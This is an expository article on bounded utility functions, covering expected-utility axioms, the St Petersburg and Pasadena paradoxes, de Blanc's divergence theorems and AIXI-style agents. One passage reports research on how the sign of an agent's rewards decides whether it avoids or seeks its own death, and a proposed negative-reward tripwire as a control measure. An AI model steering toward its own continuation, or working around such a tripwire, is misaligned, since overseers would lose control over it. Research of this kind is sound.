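# Bounded utility functions: keeping expected utility well defined for AI agents and putting moralities on one scale

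## Expected utility and how it can fail to have a value

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. A bounded utility function keeps these numbers between two finite limits, such as 0 and 1. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice under uncertainty, and AI researchers use them to specify what an artificial agent should pursue. The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the utility function is unbounded, this average may be infinite or undefined, which leaves the agent without finite values to compare. Bounds prevent this. They also give different moral theories a common range, so that an agent unsure which theory is right can weigh them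 against each other. However, bounds constrain what the agent can prefer when a very good outcome is very unlikely.

### Prospects and the preferences behind them

In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma illustrates the calculation with a choice between a year on a sailing boat and a year at home. The boat has an even chance of being seaworthy. A year on a seaworthy boat has utility 200, a year on a storm-damaged boat 20, and life as usual 100. Living on the boat is a prospect, an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Many authors call this a lottery, even when no gambling is involved. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home yields 100 for certain, so the rule favours the boat.

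In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived numbers like 200 and 20 from preferences. They considered an agent that compares prospects with finitely many outcomes, and asked what its preferences must be like for expected utility to describe them. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* lists four conditions, in a form given by N. E. Jensen in 1967.

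Preferences must be complete, meaning that given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. They must also be transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Archimedean axiom, a kind of continuity, concerns any three prospects that the agent ranks A, B, C from best to worst. Mixing A with C must give something better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and something worse than B when that chance is low enough. So however bad C is, the agent will accept a small enough chance of it to get A rather than B. Finally, independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, does not change the agent's preference between them. The rationale is that if the third prospect comes up, the agent ends in the same position either way, so only the other branch can matter.

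All of this is an idealisation. Thoma observes, for instance, that someone who has always lived in Germany may have no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming, which is different from finding them equally good.

For an agent that meets the four conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some utility function exists under which the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The construction starts by giving a worse outcome r a utility of 0 and a better outcome s a utility of 1. For an outcome x between them, the agent is offered a chance a of s, with r otherwise. The offer improves as a rises from 0 to 1, and at exactly one value of a the agent finds it as good as x. That value is the utility of x. If x is better than s, a is instead the chance of x, with r otherwise, that the agent finds as good as s for certain. Since a × u(x) must then equal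 1, the utility of x is 1/a. For example, an agent that finds a 2% chance of x, with r otherwise, just as good as s gives x a utility of 50.

The choice of r and s was arbitrary, and so were the starting numbers 0 and 1. Different choices yield a function b × u + c, with b positive, that describes the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. It is therefore meaningless to call the year on a sound boat twice as good as life at home because 200 is twice 100. Adding 100 to every utility in the example changes the ratio to 300 to 200 without changing any preference. Rescaling does preserve ratios of differences, as Thoma notes. The difference in utility between the sound boat and home is 1.25 times the difference between home and the damaged boat, on any scale that represents the agent's preferences.

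### Two senses of "utility"

The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain, which people have more or less of even when nobody is making a choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility instead represents an agent's preferences between prospects. Thoma argues for distinguishing the two because, if expected utility theory told agents to maximise their own expected pleasure, nobody could rationally make another person happier when doing so lowered their own expected pleasure. Utility that represents preferences doesn't have this consequence, because an agent may prefer anything, including that others be happy.

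Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Leonard Savage warned against confusing the utility function of expected utility theory with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and that Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The distinction matters for bounds on utility even if the older notion is meaningful. A person can hold that welfare has no ceiling, since there could always be one more happy life, and still have preferences between prospects that a utility function with values between 0 and 1 represents exactly. That person cannot, however, treat the amount of welfare and the utility as the same number.

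Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, contrasts the orthodox view, on which theorists construct utilities from preferences, with a naive view, on which utilities come first and determine what the agent ought to prefer. On the orthodox view, expected utilities match the preferences by construction. Someone who writes a utility function for an artificial agent works in the naive order. The designer chooses the utilities, the agent supplies the probabilities, and the agent's preferences are calculated from the two. This procedure does not guarantee that the expected utilities have values.

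### Unbounded is not the same as infinite

A stock example in discussions of AI is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in the world. Every possible outcome contains a finite number of paperclips, so the utility of every outcome is finite. The utility function is still unbounded, because for any number there is a possible outcome with more paperclips.

The Archimedean axiom excludes outcomes of infinite utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* illustrates this with three prizes: a cheque for $1, a cheque for $2, and something of infinite utility. No gamble between the $1 cheque and the infinite prize is exactly as good as the $2 cheque, because any positive chance of the infinite prize makes the gamble better and a zero chance makes it worse. This argument does not apply to the paperclip count, at least while prospects have finitely many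 outcomes, because an average of finitely many finite numbers is finite. Whether rationality itself requires utility to be bounded is a separate, disputed question that depends on prospects with infinitely many outcomes.

In the construction with r and s, an outcome x better than s has utility 1/a, where a is the smallest chance of x that the agent would accept in exchange for s, when the risk is getting r instead. If utilities have no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, however small, there is an outcome good enough that the agent would give up s for that chance of it. If no utility exceeds 50, the agent never accepts less than a 2% chance, however good the outcome.

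### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli described the first troublesome prospect in a letter of 1713. In the standard version of his game somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and then pays the player 2ⁿ, where n is the number of tosses. The first head comes on toss n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible outcome adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

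Every prize in the game is finite, but the expected value is infinite. The player wins 4 or less with probability 3/4, and wins more than 1,000 only if the first nine tosses all land tails, a chance of 1 in 512. Still, an agent that maximises expected value would give up any sure amount, however large, for a single play. A version of the game that stops after N tosses, and pays nothing if no head has appeared, has an expected value of exactly N. The full game is at least as good as every such version, so its expected value is greater than any finite number.

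The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed a remedy in 1728. He wrote that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and that twenty million coins are of no more use than ten million. This is in effect a bounded utility function, and even a very high bound gives the game a small, finite expected utility. If prizes above 2ᵏ count as 2ᵏ, the first k outcomes contribute 1 each and all the later ones together contribute 1, for a total of k + 1. With a bound of 2²⁰, a little over a million, the game is worth 21.

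For those who think that more money is always better, Cramér also proposed that utility is the square root of the sum won. In his version of the game, where the prizes start at one coin, this makes a play worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, independently suggested the logarithm and published the idea in 1738. Both functions flatten as the sums grow, but neither has an upper limit, and Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that large enough prizes can therefore make up for the flattening. With square-root utility, prizes of 4ⁿ coins instead of 2ⁿ have utilities of 2ⁿ, so the expectation is infinite again. For this reason modern authors state the prizes directly in units of utility. Prizes can be raised to give an infinite expectation for any utility function without an upper limit, but not for one that has a limit.

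The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because the offer requires an indefinitely large bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports a reply by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, who describe the paradox as contagious. If an agent gives the offer any probability above zero of being honest, even one in a trillion, it must multiply that probability by infinity, and the result is still infinite.

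The larger problem is that all infinite expectations are equal. In the Petrograd game, which Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008, the player receives one unit more than in the St Petersburg game no matter how the coin lands. The Petrograd game is plainly better, but both games have infinite expected utility, so the rule does not rank it higher. The rule also does not rank a 99% chance of playing the St Petersburg game above a 1% chance.

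### The Pasadena game

In the St Petersburg game, one can at least call the expectation infinite. Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, describe a game whose expectation cannot even be called that. Somebody again tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, on toss n. The player receives 2ⁿ/n units of utility if n is odd and loses that many if n is even.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
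| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| St Petersburg payoff | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Contribution to the expectation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pasadena payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 |
| Contribution to the expectation | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 |

The Pasadena contributions 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, when added in the order of the tosses. Reordering them with two negative terms after each positive one, as 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, gives a sum that approaches half that value, about 0.35. Other orders can produce any total. The positive contributions alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity, so one can choose a target, add positive terms until the running total passes it, add negative terms until the total falls back below it, and repeat. The sum converges to the target because the terms, and therefore the overshoots, shrink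 towards zero.

Nover and Hájek use an example with cards to argue that insisting on the order of the tosses does not solve the problem. Suppose the house writes the payoff for each possible outcome on a separate card, drops the stack, and picks the cards up in a different order. Each outcome still has the same payoff, so the bet is the same, and a sensible value for it should not depend on the order of the cards.

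In *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, Sprenger and Heesen call a game integrable when the sum of the absolute values of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, is finite. An integrable game has the same expectation whatever order its terms are added in. For the Pasadena game, this sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. The St Petersburg game is not integrable either, but because all its terms are positive, its expectation can by convention be written as infinity. The Pasadena game has no expectation because its probability-weighted gains and losses each add up to infinity, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

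The standard axioms do not determine a value for a game that has no expected utility. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every case, so anyone should prefer it. But *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that the axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games, so an agent could rank Pasadena above Altadena without violating them.

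### Why a bound is enough

Suppose that every outcome has a utility between two finite numbers m and M. Then for any probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1,

m = Σ pᵢm ≤ Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢM = M.

When every utility lies between a lower bound m and an upper bound M, the expected utility does too. The order of the terms does not matter, because the absolute values of the utilities average no more than the larger of |m| and |M|, which makes the utility function integrable. This holds for every prospect, including those nobody has thought of yet. Boundedness alone does not determine what a prospect is worth. Sprenger and Heesen stress that two people with different bounded utility functions will usually put different prices on the same Pasadena game.

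When outcomes form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum, and the proof requires the utility function to be measurable. This means that the agent's probabilities must cover events such as "the utility is at least 0.3". Functions that people write down in practice meet this condition. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) avoids the condition by using probabilities that are defined for every set of outcomes and need to add up correctly only for finitely many sets at a time. Every bounded function has an integral under such probabilities.

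The particular numbers m and M carry no information. If m is less than M, the formula

(u − m)/(M − m)

turns m into 0, M into 1 and everything else into a number in between. It subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so it is a rescaling and leaves every preference alone. In the sailing example m is 20 and M is 200. The damaged boat moves to 0, the sound boat to 1, and life as usual to 80/180, or about 0.44. Living on the boat now has an expected utility of 0.5, which still beats staying at home.

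When there is a best and a worst outcome, as there is here, an outcome's number on this scale is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The person in the example would be indifferent between a normal year at home and a gamble with a 44% chance of a year on a sound boat and a 56% chance of a storm-damaged boat. This does not mean that life at home contains 44% of the happiness of life at sea.

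Some bounded functions have no best outcome. Suppose the paperclip agent values n paperclips at n/(n + 1). Its utilities approach 1 but never reach it, so no outcome can serve as the top prize. The utilities can still be interpreted by comparing actual outcomes. One paperclip has utility 1/2 and three have 3/4, so the agent finds one paperclip for certain as good as a 2/3 chance of three and otherwise none. For an agent that simply counted paperclips, a 1/3 chance would be enough. Applying a function that levels off to the count therefore changes the agent's preferences, while rescaling the count does not.

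## Checking whether an AI agent's expected utilities exist

The paperclip agent's expected utilities can fail to exist even if nobody offers it a St Petersburg game. Its own uncertainty can have the same structure as the game, with ever less likely hypotheses under which there are ever more paperclips. Whether it does depends on the agent's utility function and on which hypotheses it takes seriously.

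The widest set of hypotheses in common use contains every computable environment, meaning every world whose responses to the agent could be generated by a computer program. A universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work, gives each of these environments a positive probability, usually higher for those with shorter programs.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a family of such programs. Each one replays everything the agent has observed and then simulates a long, happy human life f(m) times, where m is a number written into the program. The recorded observations and the simulation code take a fixed number of bits, c, and m takes about log₂ m more, so the program's prior probability is about 2⁻ᶜ/m. If utility is the number of happy lives and f(m) is m², the program contributes about 2⁻ᶜ × m to the expected utility. Although c is enormous,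 it is the same for every m, so the contributions eventually pass 1 and keep growing as m increases. The draft uses a function that grows much faster than m². For m = 3, which takes two bits to write, its value is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high.

The agent's experience does not help, because all of these programs reproduce it exactly.

### De Blanc's theorems

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that a very simple agent cannot avoid this problem if its utility function is computable and unbounded. The agent sends a number to its environment and gets a number back, and its utility depends on the number it gets. After trying finitely many inputs, it gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results, and some computable rule gives a positive lower bound for each of these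 probabilities. If the utility function is computable, the expected utility of an untried input converges if and only if the utility function is bounded.

Two years later, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly. The agent's utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions, and the agent compares policies, which are rules that specify an action after every possible history. If the utility function is unbounded above, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or plus infinity. If it is unbounded both above and below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The agent cannot use expected utility to choose a policy in either case.

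The 2009 theorem requires only a program that can read a finite stretch of perceptions and guarantee a minimum utility, with no limit on how high that minimum can be for different stretches. The program doesn't have to compute the utility function exactly. Suppose a sensor reports 1 whenever a machine makes a paperclip and 0 whenever it fails, and utility is the length of the first unbroken run of 1s, or zero if the run never ends. After fifty 1s and a 0, a program can guarantee a utility of 50. Longer runs allow higher guarantees, without limit, so the theorem applies.

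### How the proof works

The proof uses environments whose utility grows faster than their probability can shrink. It starts with a numbered list of all computer programs. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, ignoring programs that never finish. B is related to the busy beaver function that Tibor Radó studied in 1962, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

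To see why, suppose some computable function exceeded B from some point on. Adding a large enough constant would give a computable function F that exceeds B everywhere. By the recursion theorem, some program outputs F(p), where p is the program's own number. But B(p) is at least as large as the output of program p, so B(p) ≥ F(p), which contradicts F exceeding B everywhere.

The next step is to turn each program n into an environment. This environment replays the agent's observations so far, runs program n to get a number, searches for perceptions with at least that much utility, and presents them to the agent. If program n finishes, the search succeeds, because the utility function has no upper limit. The conversion is mechanical, so one can compute the new environment's place in the list from n, then use that place to compute a lower bound on the environment's probability.

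Let q(n) be the reciprocal of the smallest such bound among the first n conversions. Since q is computable, B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n. For each of these n, one of the first n programs outputs B(n), and the environment built from it has a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/q(n). Its contribution to the expected utility is at least

B(n) × 1/q(n) ≥ 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms of 1 or more cannot converge to a finite number.

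Flattening the utility function does not help. If utility is the logarithm of the number of paperclips, the search continues until it finds a world with enough paperclips, just as Menger used larger prizes to make expected utility infinite under Bernoulli's logarithm. Learning does not help either, because an environment that predicts all past observations with certainty never loses probability when the agent updates on them.

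### A counterexample that fails

A contributor to the forum LessWrong proposed a counterexample to the 2007 theorem. The possible worlds are functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. World fᵢ has probability 3/4ⁱ and never returns more than 2ⁱ. Utility equals the number returned and has no upper limit across worlds. But world fᵢ contributes at most 3 × 2ⁱ/4ⁱ = 3/2ⁱ to the expected utility, so the total is at most 3.

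The arithmetic is right, but this agent considers too few worlds. One function it leaves out agrees with f₄ on every input tried so far and returns −k for every other input k. This function is computable and fits the evidence as well as f₄ does, so the theorem requires it to have a positive probability, but the proposal gives it none. Other functions built the same way match the evidence and return gigantic numbers elsewhere. To exclude them, the agent would have to be certain that the world does not change its behaviour on untested inputs. That is like giving zero probability to the hypothesis that the laws of physics will fail on one particular day. The proposer accepted the objection.

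Another suggestion in the same discussion was to keep all the hypotheses and divide the probability of each by its utility. This violates the requirement of a computable lower bound. The rule that supplies the bound must return a positive number for every program, including programs that never finish, so it cannot wait for a program's output. A prior based on program length meets the requirement because the length can be read without running the program. One participant thought that the requirement made the theorem easy to oversell. The theorem does not rule out an agent whose utilities are unbounded but integrable, though the agent's prior would then have to depend on what it values.

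### De Blanc's escapes

De Blanc lists four assumptions that a designer could give up. The first is that utility depends only on perceptions. He considers this the most questionable of the four, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families. If a designer drops it, the theorem no longer applies to the agent, but the agent's expected utilities may still not exist. In the example with the simulated lives, utility depends on the number of lives rather than on what the agent sees, and the sum still diverges.

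A designer could also use a utility function that no program can compute or usefully bound from below. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, the length of the shortest program that generates them. If program number i has a probability of about 2⁻ⁱ, the expected utility exists because the complexity of what program i generates grows only about as fast as log₂ i. But few people want an agent to maximise complexity, and no agent could evaluate this function exactly.

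The third possibility is to use a smaller set of hypotheses. Every agent that anyone can build restricts its hypotheses in some way, and an agent with finitely many hypotheses, each with a finite expected utility, has finite expected utilities overall. These may still be useless as a guide. In the happy-lives example with f(m) = m², the contributions are proportional to m, so including programs up to m = 10,000 instead of m = 1,000 makes their total about 100 times as large. The agent's ranking of policies can then depend on where its designer happened to set the cutoff and on the most extravagant hypotheses that remain, a difficulty related to Pascal's mugging.

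De Blanc's last option, which he thinks may be the simplest, is to bound the utility function, so that the designer does not have to check the prior.

### How AIXI keeps its values finite

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It considers a weighted mixture of all computable environments, in which an environment's prior weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under this mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is not computable and so serves as an ideal against which to compare other agents.

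AIXI considers the kind of hypotheses that cause trouble in de Blanc's theorems. It avoids divergence through assumptions about rewards, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state explicitly. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies later rewards by discount weights that have a finite sum. The most common choice is geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight by a fixed factor g, between 0 and 1, at every step. The discounted total is then

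r₁ + g r₂ + g² r₃ + … ≤ 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

Multiplying the total by (1 − g) puts it between 0 and 1. With g = 0.99, for example, the largest possible total is 100, so the agent multiplies by 0.01.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining discount weights make up no more than a chosen fraction of the total. For g = 0.99 and a fraction of 1%, the horizon is 459 steps. Everything that happens after those 459 steps can change the agent's utility by at most 0.01.

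Both assumptions matter. Without discounting, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite total, and so does one that receives 1 at every second step. Without a limit on rewards, discounting may not be enough. If g is 1/2, rewards of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on each contribute 1 after discounting, so the total is still infinite. The limit must also be the same for all environments. If environment m has a weight of about 1/m and pays a single reward of m² at the first step, the weighted average over environments is infinite even though the total reward in each one is finite.

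In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Hutter remove the discount and instead admit only environments whose total reward stays within a fixed bound. The agent then has no built-in preference for early rewards, since each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time. This suits a game like chess, where the designer controls the scoring. For other tasks, somebody has to build the limit into the process that produces the rewards.

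### From rewards to general utility functions

AIXI maximises an external reward signal, which restricts the goals a designer can specify. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let the designer assign a utility to each complete history of actions and percepts, with or without rewards. They require the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of any infinite history determines its utility to within any chosen margin.

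An example from their paper illustrates the requirement. An agent can press a button once. Pressing at step t gives it a utility of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting, and never pressing gives it 0. All the utilities lie between 0 and 1, so every policy has an expected utility, but there is no best policy because pressing one step later is always better. The utility function is not continuous, because waiting forever has utility 0 even though the agent can still get a utility close to 1 after any finite wait.

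Continuity already bounds utility in Wyeth and Hutter's setting, without a separate assumption, because their agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts. If utilities had no limit, one could choose actions and percepts one at a time so that arbitrarily high utilities always remained possible. No initial part of the resulting infinite history would confine the utility to a narrow range, so the utility function would not be continuous there. The agent that values an unbroken run of paperclips fails the test this way, because however long the run has lasted, the agent's final utility could still be any larger number, or zero. The extension gives designers much more freedom in what the agent values, but it excludes unbounded utilities.

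### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Even when utilities are bounded, a universal agent's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Its mixture of hypotheses includes programs that predict only a finite history, such as one that produces ten percepts and then computes forever without producing an eleventh. No general method can filter out all such programs, because it would have to solve the halting problem. The agent might therefore assign 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to another, with the remaining 0.2 missing. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure.

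In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no further percepts takes no further actions. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves as though it had this probability of entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar interpretation, in which rewards after the end contribute nothing.

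Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment they call "perilous". At each step the agent chooses action 1, which is safe and pays 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the payment arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always chooses the risky action receives its first payment with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on. This policy is worth

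2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The safe policy is better if the end of the history counts as 0.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability generally corresponds to death. A program that stops producing output may be a model that has broken down, in which case the agent knows nothing about what comes next. They propose representing this ignorance with a set of probability distributions, each of which spreads the missing probability differently over possible continuations. The Choquet integral, a generalisation of the ordinary expectation, gives the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. An agent that uses it picks the policy for which this value is highest.

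In the perilous environment no reward is below 1, so the worst continuation after the predictions stop gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy receives 2 on an expected 1/3 of the total discount weight and 1 on the remaining 2/3. Its value is 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3, more than the safe policy's 1. A third treatment, Solomonoff normalisation, scales up the probabilities of the predicted percepts until they sum to 1. This removes the danger from the calculation, so the risky policy's value becomes 2.

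If action 2 can destroy the agent, the calculation with 2/3 is the only one of the three that represents the danger. The other two make sense if the hypothesis merely has nothing to predict. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth adds that any safety application is still a long way off, and that a safe and useful utility function would not be easy to write down.

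### Where the interval puts zero

For ordinary probabilities, subtracting 1 from all utilities only rescales them from [0,1] to [−1,0]. But if an ended history automatically scores 0, the subtraction does not apply to it, so its score of 0 goes from the worst possible to the best possible. Accordingly, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, say that rescaling rewards preserves the optimal policies if the environment's probabilities add up to 1.

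The perilous environment shows the effect. Each row of the table rescales the same two rewards.

| Safe and risky rewards | Safe policy | Risky policy, end scores 0 | Risky policy, Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −1/2 and 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/3 |

Halving the rewards leaves the safe policy ahead. Subtracting 1 from the halved rewards, which moves them into [−1,0], puts the risky policy ahead when the end scores 0. The ranking can also reverse when the rewards stay inside [0,1]. This happens in the third row, which uses the usual formula that sends the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, because the safe action then earns no more reward than being dead. The Choquet integral ranks the risky policy first in every row. Its ranking does not depend on where zero lies, since the worst continuation shifts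 with the other rewards.

Martin and colleagues proved a general version for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The researchers tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it becomes capable enough, but they warn that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk.

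AIXI has to learn about its environment, and each time it survives a risk, it gives more weight to hypotheses on which there was no risk. It never observes the evidence that would correct this. Martin and colleagues proved that its estimated chance of death along the path it actually takes tends to zero, even if the true chance does not. But it may still believe that actions it has never tried are fatal, so the position of zero can still affect whether it tries them.

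A designer can avoid the dependence on zero by treating the end of a history as an outcome with its own utility. The probabilities then add up to 1, and any rescaling must also apply to the end's utility. In the third row, subtracting 1 from the original rewards should also have lowered the score of each step after the end from 0 to −1. The risky policy would then be worth 1 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = −1/3, which is still worse than the safe policy's 0.

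### A checklist for a design

1. Look for finite lower and upper limits on utility that hold under every hypothesis the agent considers. If they exist, so does every expected utility, once endings have utilities too.
2. If there is no upper limit, ask whether a program could find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily high utility. If it could, and the prior has a positive, computable lower bound for every computable environment, no policy has a finite expected utility.
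3. If utility is a sum of rewards, confirm that one limit covers the rewards in all environments and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Then calculate the largest possible total.
4. Check whether the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. If they can, choose a utility for histories that end, and include it whenever the scale changes.
5. Make sure that a best policy exists. With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function is enough.

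## Deciding whether rational preferences must be bounded

A bound guarantees that an agent's expected utilities exist, whatever probabilities it uses. This is a practical reason to adopt a bound, but it does not make unbounded preferences irrational. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) reject several arguments that such preferences are irrational. They argue that bounded utilities are not a requirement on anyone's preferences just because they make a theorist's calculations easier. They also distrust the intuition that it is foolish to give up a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous reward, because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people offered no more money to save 20,000 birds than another group offered to save 2,000.

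The more serious arguments for a bound either derive it from general principles of preference or describe an agent with unbounded utility who accepts a sure loss. All of them involve either a prospect with infinitely many possible outcomes or infinitely many bets. Most of the disagreement is about whether principles that work in finite cases still apply in infinite ones.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms imply

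As long as every prospect has finitely many outcomes, an agent with unbounded utilities can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including the Archimedean axiom, also called continuity. For example, an agent whose utility equals the number of paperclips prefers one paperclip for certain to a million paperclips with any probability below one in a million. For a larger prize, that threshold is lower.

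This changes when prospects may have countably many outcomes, which means infinitely many that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose that utility has no upper limit, and choose the scale so that some outcome C has utility 0 and a better outcome B has utility 1. Choose outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with u(xₖ) ≥ 2ᵏ, and let A be the prospect that gives xₖ with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Its expected utility is infinite. For any chance q above zero, the mixture that gives A with probability q and C otherwise has an expected utility of

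q × ∞ + (1 − q) × 0 = ∞.

Every such mixture is better than B, but continuity requires some of them to be worse. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) adapts this proof from the economist David Kreps. The same argument with worse and worse outcomes shows that utility needs a lower limit too.

The proof uses expected utility to rank A, although von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes. Comparing A with truncated versions of itself fills this gap, as it did for the St Petersburg game. The agent should prefer A to A(N), which replaces every prize after the Nth with C. A(N) has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of at least N, so a chance q of A(N) has an expected utility of at least qN. If N is larger than 1/q, this chance is better than B, and by independence the same chance of A is better still.

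Someone who wants to keep unbounded utilities can refuse to consider prospects like A or reject continuity. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends continuity, along with the other axioms, by arguing that agents who violate it can end up where they started but with less money. Russell and Isaacs think continuity is attractive mainly because it is mathematically convenient, so they do not accept it as grounds for a bound.

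Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, restricted the set of prospects instead of bounding utility. He gave axioms for a set of prospects that all have finite expected utilities. The set contains every mixture of any two of its members and can include prospects with infinitely many outcomes, but utility may still be unbounded. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips could compare prospects in which each extra paperclip is half as likely as the one before. The bound therefore comes from requiring the agent to rank every countable prospect, not just from allowing infinitely many outcomes. Fishburn's approach helps an agent whose probabilities fall fast enough as utility grows, but not the agents in de Blanc's theorems, because the restriction would exclude all of their policies.

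### Savage's axiom P7

In 1954 Leonard Savage derived an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. His agent chooses between acts, each of which specifies an outcome for every possible state of the world. Under his axiom P2, the sure-thing principle, the agent's preference between two acts doesn't depend on the states in which they have the same outcome. Together with his axiom P3, this implies that replacing an act's outcome in an event of positive probability with a better outcome makes the act better.

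Savage's first six axioms establish expected utility for acts with finitely many outcomes. The seventh, P7, extends it to acts with infinitely many. If an agent prefers act f to every outcome that act g could produce, P7 requires it to find f at least as good as g. For example, someone who would rather have a holiday than any prize in a raffle should find the holiday at least as good as a raffle ticket. A matching condition applies when f is worse than every outcome of g.

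Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, published a proof that Savage's axioms, including the harmless-looking P7, force utility to be bounded, and credited its main idea to Savage. The proof compares two St Petersburg gambles. Suppose utility has no upper limit, and let f be the standard game, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility.

1. The agent prefers f to any single outcome, again because f is at least as good as every truncated version.
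2. Let g be the same gamble as f, except that it pays 4 instead of 2 when the first toss lands heads. By the sure-thing principle, g is better than f.
3. Every outcome of g is a single outcome, so by step 1 the agent prefers f to each of them. By P7, f is at least as good as g, which contradicts step 2.

Fishburn used a slightly weaker form of P7, but the difference is unimportant because Wakker (2020) proved in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7* that Fishburn's form implies Savage's.

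A defender of unbounded utility can reply that the raffle is a poor guide to St Petersburg gambles. A raffle ticket is never worth more than the best prize, whereas a St Petersburg gamble is worth more than every prize it could pay, so comparing f with each prize of g reveals little about how f compares with g. Dropping P7 removes the contradiction, but the remaining axioms no longer guarantee that expected utility describes the agent's preferences between acts with infinitely many outcomes. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* stays close to Savage and removes the bound by allowing some acts to be incomparable.

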